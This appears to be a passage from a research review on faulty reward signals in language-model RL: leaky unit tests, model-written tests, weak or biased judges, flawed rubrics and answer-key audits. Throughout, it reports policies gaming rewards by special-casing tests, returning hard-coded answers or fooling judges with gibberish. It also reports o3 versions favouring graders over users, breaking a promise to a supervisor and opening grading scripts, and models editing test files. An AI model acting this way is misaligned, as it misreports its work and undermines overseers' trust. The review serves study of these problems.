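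The hard puzzles may explain the difference. Policies can learn to solve most of the sums, so a rare trick has to compete with correct answers that also earn the reward. When no rollout finds a puzzle's rule, a single rollout that happens to contain a list is the only one with a positive advantage. Lyu and colleagues also found that policies exploited model judges when training on hard problems but not on easy ones. On an easy puzzle, where every rollout already finds a real rule, the rewards are all the same and don't push the policy towards lists. That would explain why the score on renamed puzzles levelled off instead of collapsing.

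## Unit tests as the answer key for code

Many different programs can solve the same coding task, so the answer key is usually a set of unit tests. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the result with a stored output. In the simplest setup, the model gets a reward of 1 if its program passes every test. The developer wants a program that works on every input the task allows, but the tests cover only a few of them.

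Suppose the task is to write a function, is_leap, that says whether a year is a leap year. The suite has two tests: 2024 must give True, and 2023 must give False. This program passes both:

def is_leap(year): return year == 2024

So does a program that returns True for every year divisible by 4, a natural mistake for anyone who forgets that 1900 was not a leap year. A test for 1900 would catch only the second program, and a test for 2000, which was a leap year, would catch only the first.

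Real suites have gaps like these too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which using 80 times as many tests lowered models' measured HumanEval scores by up to 28.9%.

An incomplete suite produces false positives, but no false negatives as long as each test is right. J for the task is then 1 minus the false-positive rate, so it cannot fall below zero. A wrong entry in a mathematics key is worse because it also rejects the right answer. (A policy that can alter the tests, or the program that runs them, doesn't need a gap at all.)

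### Training on a leaky suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested what such gaps do to a policy. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main measurements and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data. The tasks came from MBPP, a public set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extension, MBPP+, has about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise.

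Zhang trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 exercises for 400 steps of GRPO. Programs earned the reward by passing the original tests in the leaky runs and the extra tests instead in the hardened runs. The setup was otherwise identical, with five random seeds for each version.

The leaky runs earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but the hardened runs finished only 0.20 points ahead on 292 held-out problems. Both were scored there with the extra tests, which if anything should favour the hardened runs. The upper confidence limit on the gap was 0.75 points, and Zhang had decided beforehand that a gap of 1.5 points or more would count as harm.

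This rules out a large loss, but training added only about 2 points to held-out accuracy in both versions, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be about a third of the gain.

Zhang could also predict where the false positives would occur. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each exercise, and the exercise's leakiness was the share of those passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. On the 77 exercises with any measured leakiness, 45.9% of the rewarded programs in the leaky runs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing 18 of the 250 test suites would have removed about half of all false positives.

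Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models. The second column gives the rank correlation between leakiness before training and the share of false positives during training.

| Model | Correlation with leakiness | False positives that were truly wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.81 | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 62.8% |

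The last column is needed because the extra tests are sometimes wrong too. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs and found that only about half of the programs were wrong. One exercise asks for the longest run of capital letters. For "Aaa" the answer is 1, but the extra tests accept only 0 because their expected outputs came from a buggy reference solution. Other extra tests used inputs that the exercise did not allow, or rejected programs that were correct but slow. The estimate for Qwen fell from 69% to 48% as Zhang found more such cases. The Llama figure was checked least, so it may be too high.

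An average over all held-out problems could hide harm on the leaky ones. On the 47 held-out exercises with measured leakiness, the hardened Qwen runs finished 1.6 points ahead of the leaky runs. But five exercises accounted for most of that difference, and with DeepSeek the leaky runs finished 1.4 points ahead. Zhang had not planned this comparison and treats it as exploratory.

### Why the policy did not learn the gaps

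If the policy had been learning to exploit the tests, false positives would have become more common. In the Qwen runs, they made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which is no clear change. Zhang then trained the other two models for 800 steps, with three seeds for each version, and again found no growth. The DeepSeek runs are fairly strong evidence that false positives did not increase much, since a rise of 3.4 points or more would probably have been detected. The Llama runs are weaker evidence, because a four-point rise would have gone undetected nearly two times in three.

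The way GRPO assigns advantages helps explain this. Suppose the policy writes eight programs for is_leap. Three are right, two return True for every year divisible by 4, and three crash. The two-test suite rewards the first five, so each of them gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each crash gets −1.29. The update makes all five rewarded programs more likely, without favoring the wrong ones over the right ones. If their probabilities rise in the same proportion, the policy will learn to avoid crashing, but two fifths of the rewarded programs will still be wrong at the end of training.

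In the Qwen runs, every passing program was wrong in 11.9% of the groups where at least one passed, so all of the positive advantage in those groups went to wrong programs. But the mistakes had little in common. On the exercise with the largest persistent leak, which is to check whether brackets balance, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of error. On 9 of the 11 most persistent leaks, the typical wrong output made up at least as large a share of false positives before training as after.

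The gaps in the tests also differ from one exercise to the next. Code that treats 1900 as a leap year passes the leap-year tests, but the same mistake earns nothing on an exercise about brackets. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, writing "python" earned the reward on every sum, so each success strengthened a habit that would be rewarded again on the next one.

For a policy to learn to exploit the gaps in its tests, a single habit would have to work on many test suites, appear in the rollouts, and earn the reward more often than an honest attempt. Writing a special case for each test meets the first condition if the policy can read or guess the tests, because almost any function has an equivalent of "return year == 2024". Hard tasks, such as Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, make the third condition easier to meet because honest attempts fail more often. Zhang's exercises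 were short and the models small, so the results are weak evidence about large models working on long programs. Zhang cites a study of coding agents in which the gap between passing the tests and meeting the specification grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

More capable agents do write special cases. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined solutions used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Its developers had kept these solutions because they passed their tasks' tests. One solution skipped the exact path that a test checked. Another checked for the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a hard-coded table. Rajan ran 873 solutions that differed from the reference and had language models review those that behaved differently from it on a case described in the task. The first review judged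 60 of the 873 (6.9%) to be wrong. Many of these may be honest mistakes, but the fine-tuning was supervised, so the model learned from all of them.

### Tests written by language models

A language model can write extra tests cheaply, but the tests can be wrong. Rajan tried this on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Each task describes a bug, and the project's own tests are used to check whether a patch, a proposed change to the code, fixes it. The reference patch is the one the project's developers adopted.

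Rajan first asked Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, and it found at least one for 11 of 49 tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on about 28, so the measured share of test suites that accept a wrong patch depends on which model searches for one. Both models saw part of the reference patch, which a model in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on about 16.

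Sonnet 4 then wrote tests meant to reject the wrong patches. Rajan ran these repair tests on the reference patch, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result rejected it, a defect rate of 61.9%. Inspection of six failures showed mundane bugs, such as importing a module from the wrong place, passing the same argument twice, or asserting the opposite of the documented behavior.

The 61.9% is not a general error rate for tests written by models, because these tests covered only 11 tasks. A failed test also triggered another attempt, so tasks that were difficult to test could contribute several failures. And Sonnet 4 is an old model by now.

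The effect of a faulty test on training would depend on the type of bug. If a test crashes because of a bad import, every program fails, so the test acts like an inactive wrong label. A false assertion can be worse. Suppose a model adds a test to the leap-year suite that requires True for 2100. The right program now fails, because 2100 will not be a leap year, but the program that accepts every year divisible by 4 still passes. J for the task is now negative, as it was for the apple question with 12 in the key. The usual difficulty filter would remove the task with the bad import but keep the one with the false assertion.

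Running each new test on the reference solution catches both bugs, but it does not show that the test rejects the wrong program it was written for. Among tests that had passed this check, Rajan could run the code to settle 42 of a model judge's verdicts that a test would block a particular wrong patch. In 16 of the 42, the wrong patch passed the test. Later, Rajan required every new test to accept the reference and reject the wrong fix, and obtained such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-agent-LM's training data. Model-written tests can therefore be useful when a trusted solution is available to check them. Many training sets lack one. *Olmo 3*, for example, checked model-written tests against a solution also written by a model.

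### Why the direction of error depends on the author

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker accepts too much or rejects too much depends on what it checks and who built it. For unit tests, this depends largely on what the test writer was trying to do and what they checked the tests against.

Someone who writes three tests for a short exercise usually picks typical inputs and knows the correct outputs. Correct programs pass, but so do programs that fail only on unusual inputs. A model that writes a test to defeat a particular wrong patch looks for a narrow case where the patch should fail. If the model misunderstands the code there, its test can require behavior that the correct patch lacks. Automatically generated tests such as those in MBPP+ take their expected outputs from a reference solution, so they reproduce its bugs and reject programs that avoid them.

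Human-written tests can also reject correct solutions. Developers often write tests alongside their own patch, and those tests may require details missing from the bug report, such as the exact wording of an error message. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered hard tasks, and tests that reject correct solutions make a task look hard. The benchmark also has tests that accept wrong patches.

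*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) looked for such excessive demands in SWE-Gym, a collection of similar training tasks. When a model flagged a test as possibly too strict, a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the reference solution on the flagged detail. Running the tests showed whether they rejected the patch. The usual repair added the missing requirement to the description and left the tests unchanged. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the final checks, which also looked for hints that gave away the solution.

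### Whether faulty tasks affect the next model

Language models increasingly write and check training tasks. In September 2026, some practitioners claimed that a model trained on faulty tasks learns shortcuts, then passes them on to the next model when it writes and checks that model's tasks. AI companies' reports from 2026 support parts of this claim, but none tests all of it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides the best evidence that faulty tasks can change a model's general behaviour. Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its own training environments (tasks with their checkers) that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, the model went to great lengths for a high score, including attacking simulated outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models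 behaved as badly. But Anthropic deliberately concentrated faulty environments in this training, and it does not report asking the model to write or check new tasks.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread between models. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. The habit spread to answers without that personality, and OpenAI found many examples in the data used to fine-tune a later model, GPT-5.5. Reusing model-written answers as training data could therefore have passed the habit on. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the faulty reward, so the reward may have affected it directly. The habit also concerned style, which is quite different from writing a bad test.

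Outside the companies, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that ways of exploiting a reward can pass from a capable teacher model to students fine-tuned on its outputs. The transfer was limited, and in several cases the exploits lasted longer in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning than in the students. The special cases in SWE-agent-LM's training data could spread the same way.

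The claim about checking has weaker support. In a separate exploratory experiment, Zhang asked two large models to tell right programs from false positives. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked a right program above a false positive 89% of the time when a small model had written them, but only 62% of the time when it had written them itself. Guessing would give 50%. The two large models did about as badly when they judged each other's programs, so the lower score may reflect false positives that are harder for any model to spot, rather than leniency towards its own mistakes.

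Anthropic also reports that its automated monitors correctly flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. During a roughly month-long freeze that began in April 2026, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks. It blames the backlog on producing environments faster than it could vet them, and does not mention shortcuts inherited from earlier models.

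According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, a lower rate than any earlier model in the comparison. This counts against the idea that shortcuts build up steadily from one generation to the next, since newer models would then be expected to cheat more. But Anthropic was also working to prevent such a build-up. In February, it undid three days of that model's training after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In September, Anthropic wrote that reducing such behaviour becomes harder as models advance.

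The same faults can also return without any model passing them on. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, describe Chinese AI companies buying unreliable environments from outside suppliers and assigning too few people to check them. They report that two thirds of the environments Xiaomi released for its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in the Git logs, which record past changes to the code. A supplier that repeats a mistake every year would produce much the same pattern as a model that inherits it. A company could tell these two causes apart by training one copy of a model on faulty tasks and another on repaired versions, having both write and check new tasks, and counting the faults.

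## A weaker model as judge during training

Unit tests and stored answers work only when a program can check whether an output is correct. For medical advice, essays and ordinary conversation, developers usually have a language model read each output and assign the reward. This judge may be given a reference answer, a rubric (a list of criteria that a good output meets), or only the question. *Olmo 3* used such a judge for general chat.

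A wrong entry in a fixed answer key affects one question, but a judge's mistakes depend on how the output reads. If a confident tone raises the judge's score on one question, it will probably do so on thousands of others. The judge's errors are systematic, like those Egashira and colleagues planted, but here nobody has a list of the triggers.

The error rate can also change while the judge stays the same. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a judge with no reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes look more like right answers. The judge also rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

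### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Judges and rules are easy to compare in mathematics, because both can use the same reference answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 8,000 model responses to questions from four public training sets and had GPT-4o mark them. On a sample of 1,000, its marks agreed closely with human annotators' marks. Measured against GPT-4o's marks, the rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of a strong reasoning model's right answers, often because they were written in a different form from the reference, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". The rules rejected fewer right answers from weaker models, so the problem grows as models improve.

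The researchers then added a judge that read only the answers the rule had rejected, so it could remove false negatives but also add false positives. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The policy averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rule alone. A judge much smaller than the policy can therefore help when it has a reference answer and a reliable rule has already handled the easy cases.

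Next, they fine-tuned the judge on marked examples. Among the answers that the rule had rejected, the judge now recovered 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But after about 450 steps of policy training, the reward from the judge jumped while the reward according to GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the judge accepted both. The policy's best score was 55.6%, hardly better than with the rule alone, and its accuracy later collapsed.

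The 8,000 responses could not have revealed this weakness, because models seldom answer a mathematics question with a brace until something rewards them for it. Short strings with no content can fool many judges, including the untrained one that this policy never exploited, so a training run without exploitation does not show that a judge is safe.

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning. The reward xVerify gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They suggest that an output has more opportunity to mislead a judge that writes out its reasoning. That is plausible, but xVerify also had different training data and twice as many parameters as the judge that failed, so a single run can't show whether the lack of written reasoning made the difference.

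### Wrong credits under a rubric

With a rubric, the judge decides whether the output meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the credited criteria divided by the total weight. Suppose someone asks how to treat a mild sunburn. The rubric gives two points for both recommending a cool compress and warning against ice on the skin, and one point for advising a doctor's visit if large blisters form. An answer that includes the compress and the doctor's visit but not the warning about ice should earn 1/3. A lenient judge credits the first criterion for the compress alone and gives a reward of 1.

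*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens as a policy trains. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. A panel of three leading models from different companies then reviewed these new credits, and a credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

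| Subject | Judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the additional reward the policy was gaining came from the judge's mistakes. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same increase, so using a more capable policy did not prevent the problem.

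In 36% of its mistakes, the judge credited an output that met only part of a criterion, as in the sunburn example. In 35%, it treated something implied as if the output had stated it, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions, and the proportions hardly changed during training. The policy apparently wrote more and more answers that came close to meeting the criteria, rather than finding a particular word or phrase that fooled the judge.

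HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, provided an outside check. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, even though the reward from GPT-4o-mini was still rising. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the score reached 0.316. Training with the weaker judge therefore helped at first and did harm later, much as supervised students first learned the task from weak labels and then learned the labels' mistakes.

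Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way for a developer without a panel to decide when to stop training, using only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write ten answers per question, and measure how much less probable those answers become when they remove the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, but the judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run.

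### How accurate a judge has to be

These runs suggest that 83% agreement is too low and 92% is high enough, but a judge with 83% agreement can give many undeserved rewards when most outputs fail. Agreement counts every verdict equally, while the policy learns mainly from the outputs that earn credit. Suppose the panel accepts 30 of every 100 criteria, roughly the untrained policy's level on the medical questions. At the error rates that Mahmoud and colleagues measured, GPT-4o-mini would wrongly reject about 7 of those 30 and wrongly accept about 10 of the other 70, so almost a third of the 33 credits it gave would be wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives about 15%.

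The same figures give J ≈ 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini and J ≈ 0.82 for GPT-OSS-120B. Both are clearly positive, so Rad and colleagues' theory would predict that both policies keep improving, with the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B improving faster. But the theory assumes constant error rates, and GPT-4o-mini gave wrong credit more often as the policy adapted to it.

Accuracy on fixed data can also rank judges in the wrong order, as the fine-tuned judge in mathematics showed, and the same judge can lead to different outcomes. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs that used the same judge on MATH problems and differed only in their random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly because the policy settled on empty outputs. Since all ten runs shared a judge, no accuracy threshold could separate the ones that collapsed from the rest. High accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence for accepting a judge than low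 accuracy is for rejecting one. In another study they cite, a coding policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge levelled off, reaching a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter judge.

### Which biases a policy finds

A real judge has many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore added known biases. One judge scored each output against the rubric. A second judge checked for a particular feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. The policy was Qwen3-4B and both judges were much larger, so the experiment concerns biased judges rather than weak ones.

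The researchers trained on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench. They treated a bias as learned once the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among top-scoring outputs. The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps, before any bias had spread. It divides the odds that a good output has the feature by the same odds for the other outputs. If 20% of good outputs praise themselves and 32% of the others do, the ratio is (0.20/0.80)/(0.32/0.68) ≈ 0.53. The last column gives the final percentage score on a related test. Without any bonus, the scores were 33.3 for VerInstruct and 47.4 for HealthBench.

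| Dataset | Feature with a bonus | Step when learned | Odds ratio | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | A warm tone | Not learned | – | – |
| HealthBench | A warm tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
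| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | A fixed layout | Not learned | – | – |

The policy generally learned a bias sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good outputs. Wang and colleagues explain that ordinary rewards then make the feature more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often. This resembles the role of conditional advantage in the experiments with sums. They think the two unlearned features were too rare in their datasets, and the policy might still have learned them in a longer run.

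Once the policy had found a bias, it usually exploited that bias quickly. For every feature except the fixed layout, the share of outputs with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps. Qwen3-4B produced the fixed layout only 66% of the time even when asked to, compared with 95% or more for the other features. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of outputs, and changing the size of the bonus made little difference.

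Self-praise was the last bias the policy learned on both datasets, and it did the most damage. The policy showed no sign of self-praise at step 300, but it finished training well below its starting score on each related test.

### When the rubric is wrong

Suppose the sunburn answer now includes the warning about ice, so it meets both criteria, but it also recommends rubbing butter on the burn and goes on for another five paragraphs. Even a perfect judge has to give it the full reward, because no criterion mentions bad advice or padding. This is a rubric error, which is like a mistake in a fixed answer key. Replacing the judge can correct only judge errors, which are like mistakes by the checker.

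Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem in the medical run with the strong judge. They asked the panel to compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall.

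The rubrics may help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Over training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of false claims rose with it. This evidence is only correlational, because nobody trained a second policy on more balanced rubrics. The stronger judge still roughly halved the loss of overall quality compared with GPT-4o-mini.

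This also limits what the HealthBench scores can show. In the strong-judge run, the score rose by about half, but the panel, judging without rubrics, rated the trained policy's answers to HealthBench questions slightly worse overall than the original model's. A benchmark with its own rubrics can show that a judge is too lenient, but it may miss the same problems as the rubrics used in training.

Two recent methods modify the judge's rubric. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training. Leaving out criteria may make a judge's mistakes harder to exploit, but if the rubric has no penalty for bad advice, only a repair can add one.

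### Judges that share mistakes

Most of these findings depend on stronger judges to mark the weaker one's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) follows the same plan, with a stronger judge from a different model family, and warns that its verdicts are not the truth. The plan works less well if judges tend to be wrong about the same outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. By a standard formula, *n* judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

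n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Nine judges are worth two if ρ is about 0.44, and three judges with the same correlation are worth only about 1.6.

The panel in the rubric experiments may have this weakness. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but scored only about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages performance on passes and fails, against medical experts' verdicts on a separate set of answers. The two training judges, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o-mini, scored 80 and 76, so they were closer together by the experts' standard than by the panel's. Experts disagree with each other about as much, so this does not prove that the panel was wrong. But the exact figures of 39% and 65% are less certain than the existence of a difference between the judges.

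### Learning one labeller or looking for labellers

A policy can exploit a judge without representing the judge at all. For example, a policy that has learned to multiply the numbers in every word problem will keep multiplying when the answer key changes. Another policy might have learned to work out which answers the key rewards and give those, so it would multiply under one key and solve the problem properly under another.

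In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight over some stretches of capability training. The increase appeared in safety tests, capability tests and games. But a model can mention its grader and then ignore it, or do what the grader rewards without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured behaviour. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

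Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other set reverses these preferences. If the model's coding style follows the grader in both copies, its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The conflict between grader and users matters because a model told only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

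The team applied this to four saved versions of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed comparatively little between versions when the conflict was between two of those three instead.

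A test of honesty gave a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so by default it behaved as if what mattered was finishing the task.

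These results favour the second explanation, a general habit of doing whatever the grader rewards. The invented preferences were new to the model, so it could not have learned them as shortcuts during its original training. Results from two models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also support this explanation. Both models had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the test files. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's own summary, says that such cheating could be a narrow trick, like always skipping difficult tests. But in one of the models, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat raised the average effect of the grader's supposed Python preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points, although the documents never mentioned test files. In the other, Kimi K2.5, the effect rose only from 2 to 15 percentage points.

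The documents told the models what the grader rewarded, however, so the experiment shows that they use such information, but not that they look for it. Separate evidence of looking comes from o3, whose early and late versions both searched for or opened the grading script, in up to a third of attempts on some tests. Højmark and colleagues do not report that this became more common with training. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the two versions also wrote about their grader almost equally often, in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

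The trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Later versions might have absorbed the documents better, but the team checked this and several other explanations and found none that accounted for the change. If the habit is general, the usual method of testing a policy against a trusted answer key reveals less about what it has learned, because a policy that recognises the test can answer correctly there and still follow a mistaken judge elsewhere.

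## Auditing an answer key: the text-to-SQL case and the methods available

After their mathematics experiments, Zhu and Kang studied an answer key with human errors. The task was text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a plain-language question into a database query. They drew 600 items at random from the training set of BIRD, a widely used public dataset, and found that 372 of them (62%) needed correction.

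One researcher proposed each correction and a second checked it independently, repeating the process until the correction passed. A third researcher stepped in when the two disagreed, which happened twice. A checker can easily miss the same errors as the proposer, so having only two disagreements does not prove that the corrected key is nearly perfect.

They then trained five open models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, once on the original items and once on the corrected ones. The checker ran the policy's query and the key's query, and gave a reward of 1 if the results matched. Every model was 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected items than on the original ones. The forward correction, which adjusts rewards for a known error rate, still left the models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on the corrected items, even when it used the measured rate of 62%.

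The test set was a separate group of 498 BIRD items. Another team, Arcwise, had corrected 161 of them, but *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 263 of the same 498, so about a fifth of the test items were probably still wrong. If the models trained on the original key had picked up the annotators' habits, those items would have inflated their scores, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

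People wrote this key, so the experiment shows how much repairing it helps, not whether a policy imitates a machine labeller. The only hint of imitation comes from a sample of 100 other BIRD items, in which Jin and colleagues found several queries that counted the same thing more than once because the annotators had left out the keyword DISTINCT. A fine-tuned model, SFT CodeS-15B, made the same mistake on two of these items and was marked correct under the original key. Two items are very little evidence, and forgetting DISTINCT is a natural mistake.

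### One corrected item

The item below comes from BIRD's development set, not from the 600 training items.

| Part | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who had the slowest third lap among drivers in the French Grand Prix? | The same, but for all years of the race, and asking for the driver's ID |
| Query | Sorts the lap times as text | Converts each time to milliseconds, then sorts |
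| Database | No third lap that exposes the mistake | One invented driver with a third lap of 11:00.365 |

Sorting as text compares one character at a time, so 11:00.365 counts as less than 2:05.000 because 1 comes before 2. The wrong query still returned the right driver in the original database, so the checker would have rewarded a policy for making the same mistake. Because the question was vague, a policy could also reasonably have answered with the driver's name, but it would have received no reward because the key returned an ID.

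Repairing an item can therefore mean changing the question or the data as well as the stored answer. If the corrections to the training items also changed the questions, some of the gain in accuracy may have come from clearer questions.

Among the 263 faulty items, 58% involved a misunderstanding of the database, and one misunderstanding often spoiled several items. For example, the documentation for a database of Californian schools described a column as useless although it separates schools from school districts, and at least five queries about schools left out the necessary filter on that column. A policy can learn errors that share a cause, but these errors are also easier to find, because an auditor who has found one can look for others in the same database.

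### Recording provenance

An audit is easiest when the developer records the answer key's history while making it. Saving this history takes almost no work, but reconstructing it later is slow and sometimes impossible. The table shows such a record for an invented word problem.

| Field | Example | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Item 312 of a public problem collection | Finding other keys that copied the same entry |
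| Labeller | A 7-billion-parameter model, with its version and prompt | Running the labeller again on new questions |
| Votes | 9 of 16 answers agreed | Checking the least certain entries first |
| Filters | Kept because the policy matched the key on 3 of 8 attempts | Seeing that any remaining error is probably active |
| Shared ancestry | Labeller and policy fine-tuned from the same base model | Expecting the two to share mistakes |
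| Changes | Answer replaced once, by a stronger model | Separating original entries from repaired ones |

The filter and ancestry fields of a provenance record matter most in RLVR, because they suggest how many of the answer key's wrong entries are active. But the record does not identify which entries are wrong, so someone has to look at the answers to find them.

### Relabelling a random sample

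The next step is to draw entries at random and have a person, or several people, answer the questions again. Ideally they do not see the stored answer first. If *p* is the share of the *n* sampled entries that turn out to be wrong, the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the error rate of the whole key:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Ten errors among 200 entries give a range of 2.7% to 9.0% for the error rate, and the 372 errors among 600 BIRD items give 58% to 66%. Zhu and Kang's first look at the mathematics key found eight errors among 20, which gives 22% to 61%. That is enough to show that something is wrong with the key, but not much more.

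A developer whose key mixes several labellers should sample each one separately, because one bad source can go unnoticed when the others are mostly correct. The interval describes only how common errors are. To find out which errors are active, the auditor can run the policy several times on each question with a wrong entry and count how often its answer matches that entry. A sample can easily miss rare patterns. A mistake that affects one entry in 500 has only about a one in three chance of appearing in a sample of 200.

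Auditors make mistakes too. If the true error rate is *e*, the auditor misses a share *m* of wrong entries and wrongly rejects a share *f* of right ones, then

observed error rate = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f

If 5% of entries are wrong (*e*), and the auditor misses 20% of those errors (*m*) and flags 3% of the correct entries (*f*), it reports an error rate of 6.9%. When most entries are right, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than missed errors. If *m* and *f* are known, subtracting *f* from the observed rate and dividing by 1 − *f* − *m*, the auditor's own J, recovers *e*. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that the same problem affects any model judge that a developer calibrates on human labels, because the judge's measured error rates then describe its agreement with the people and not with the truth. The paper's correction assumes that the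 judge and the people err independently.

### Searching for likely errors

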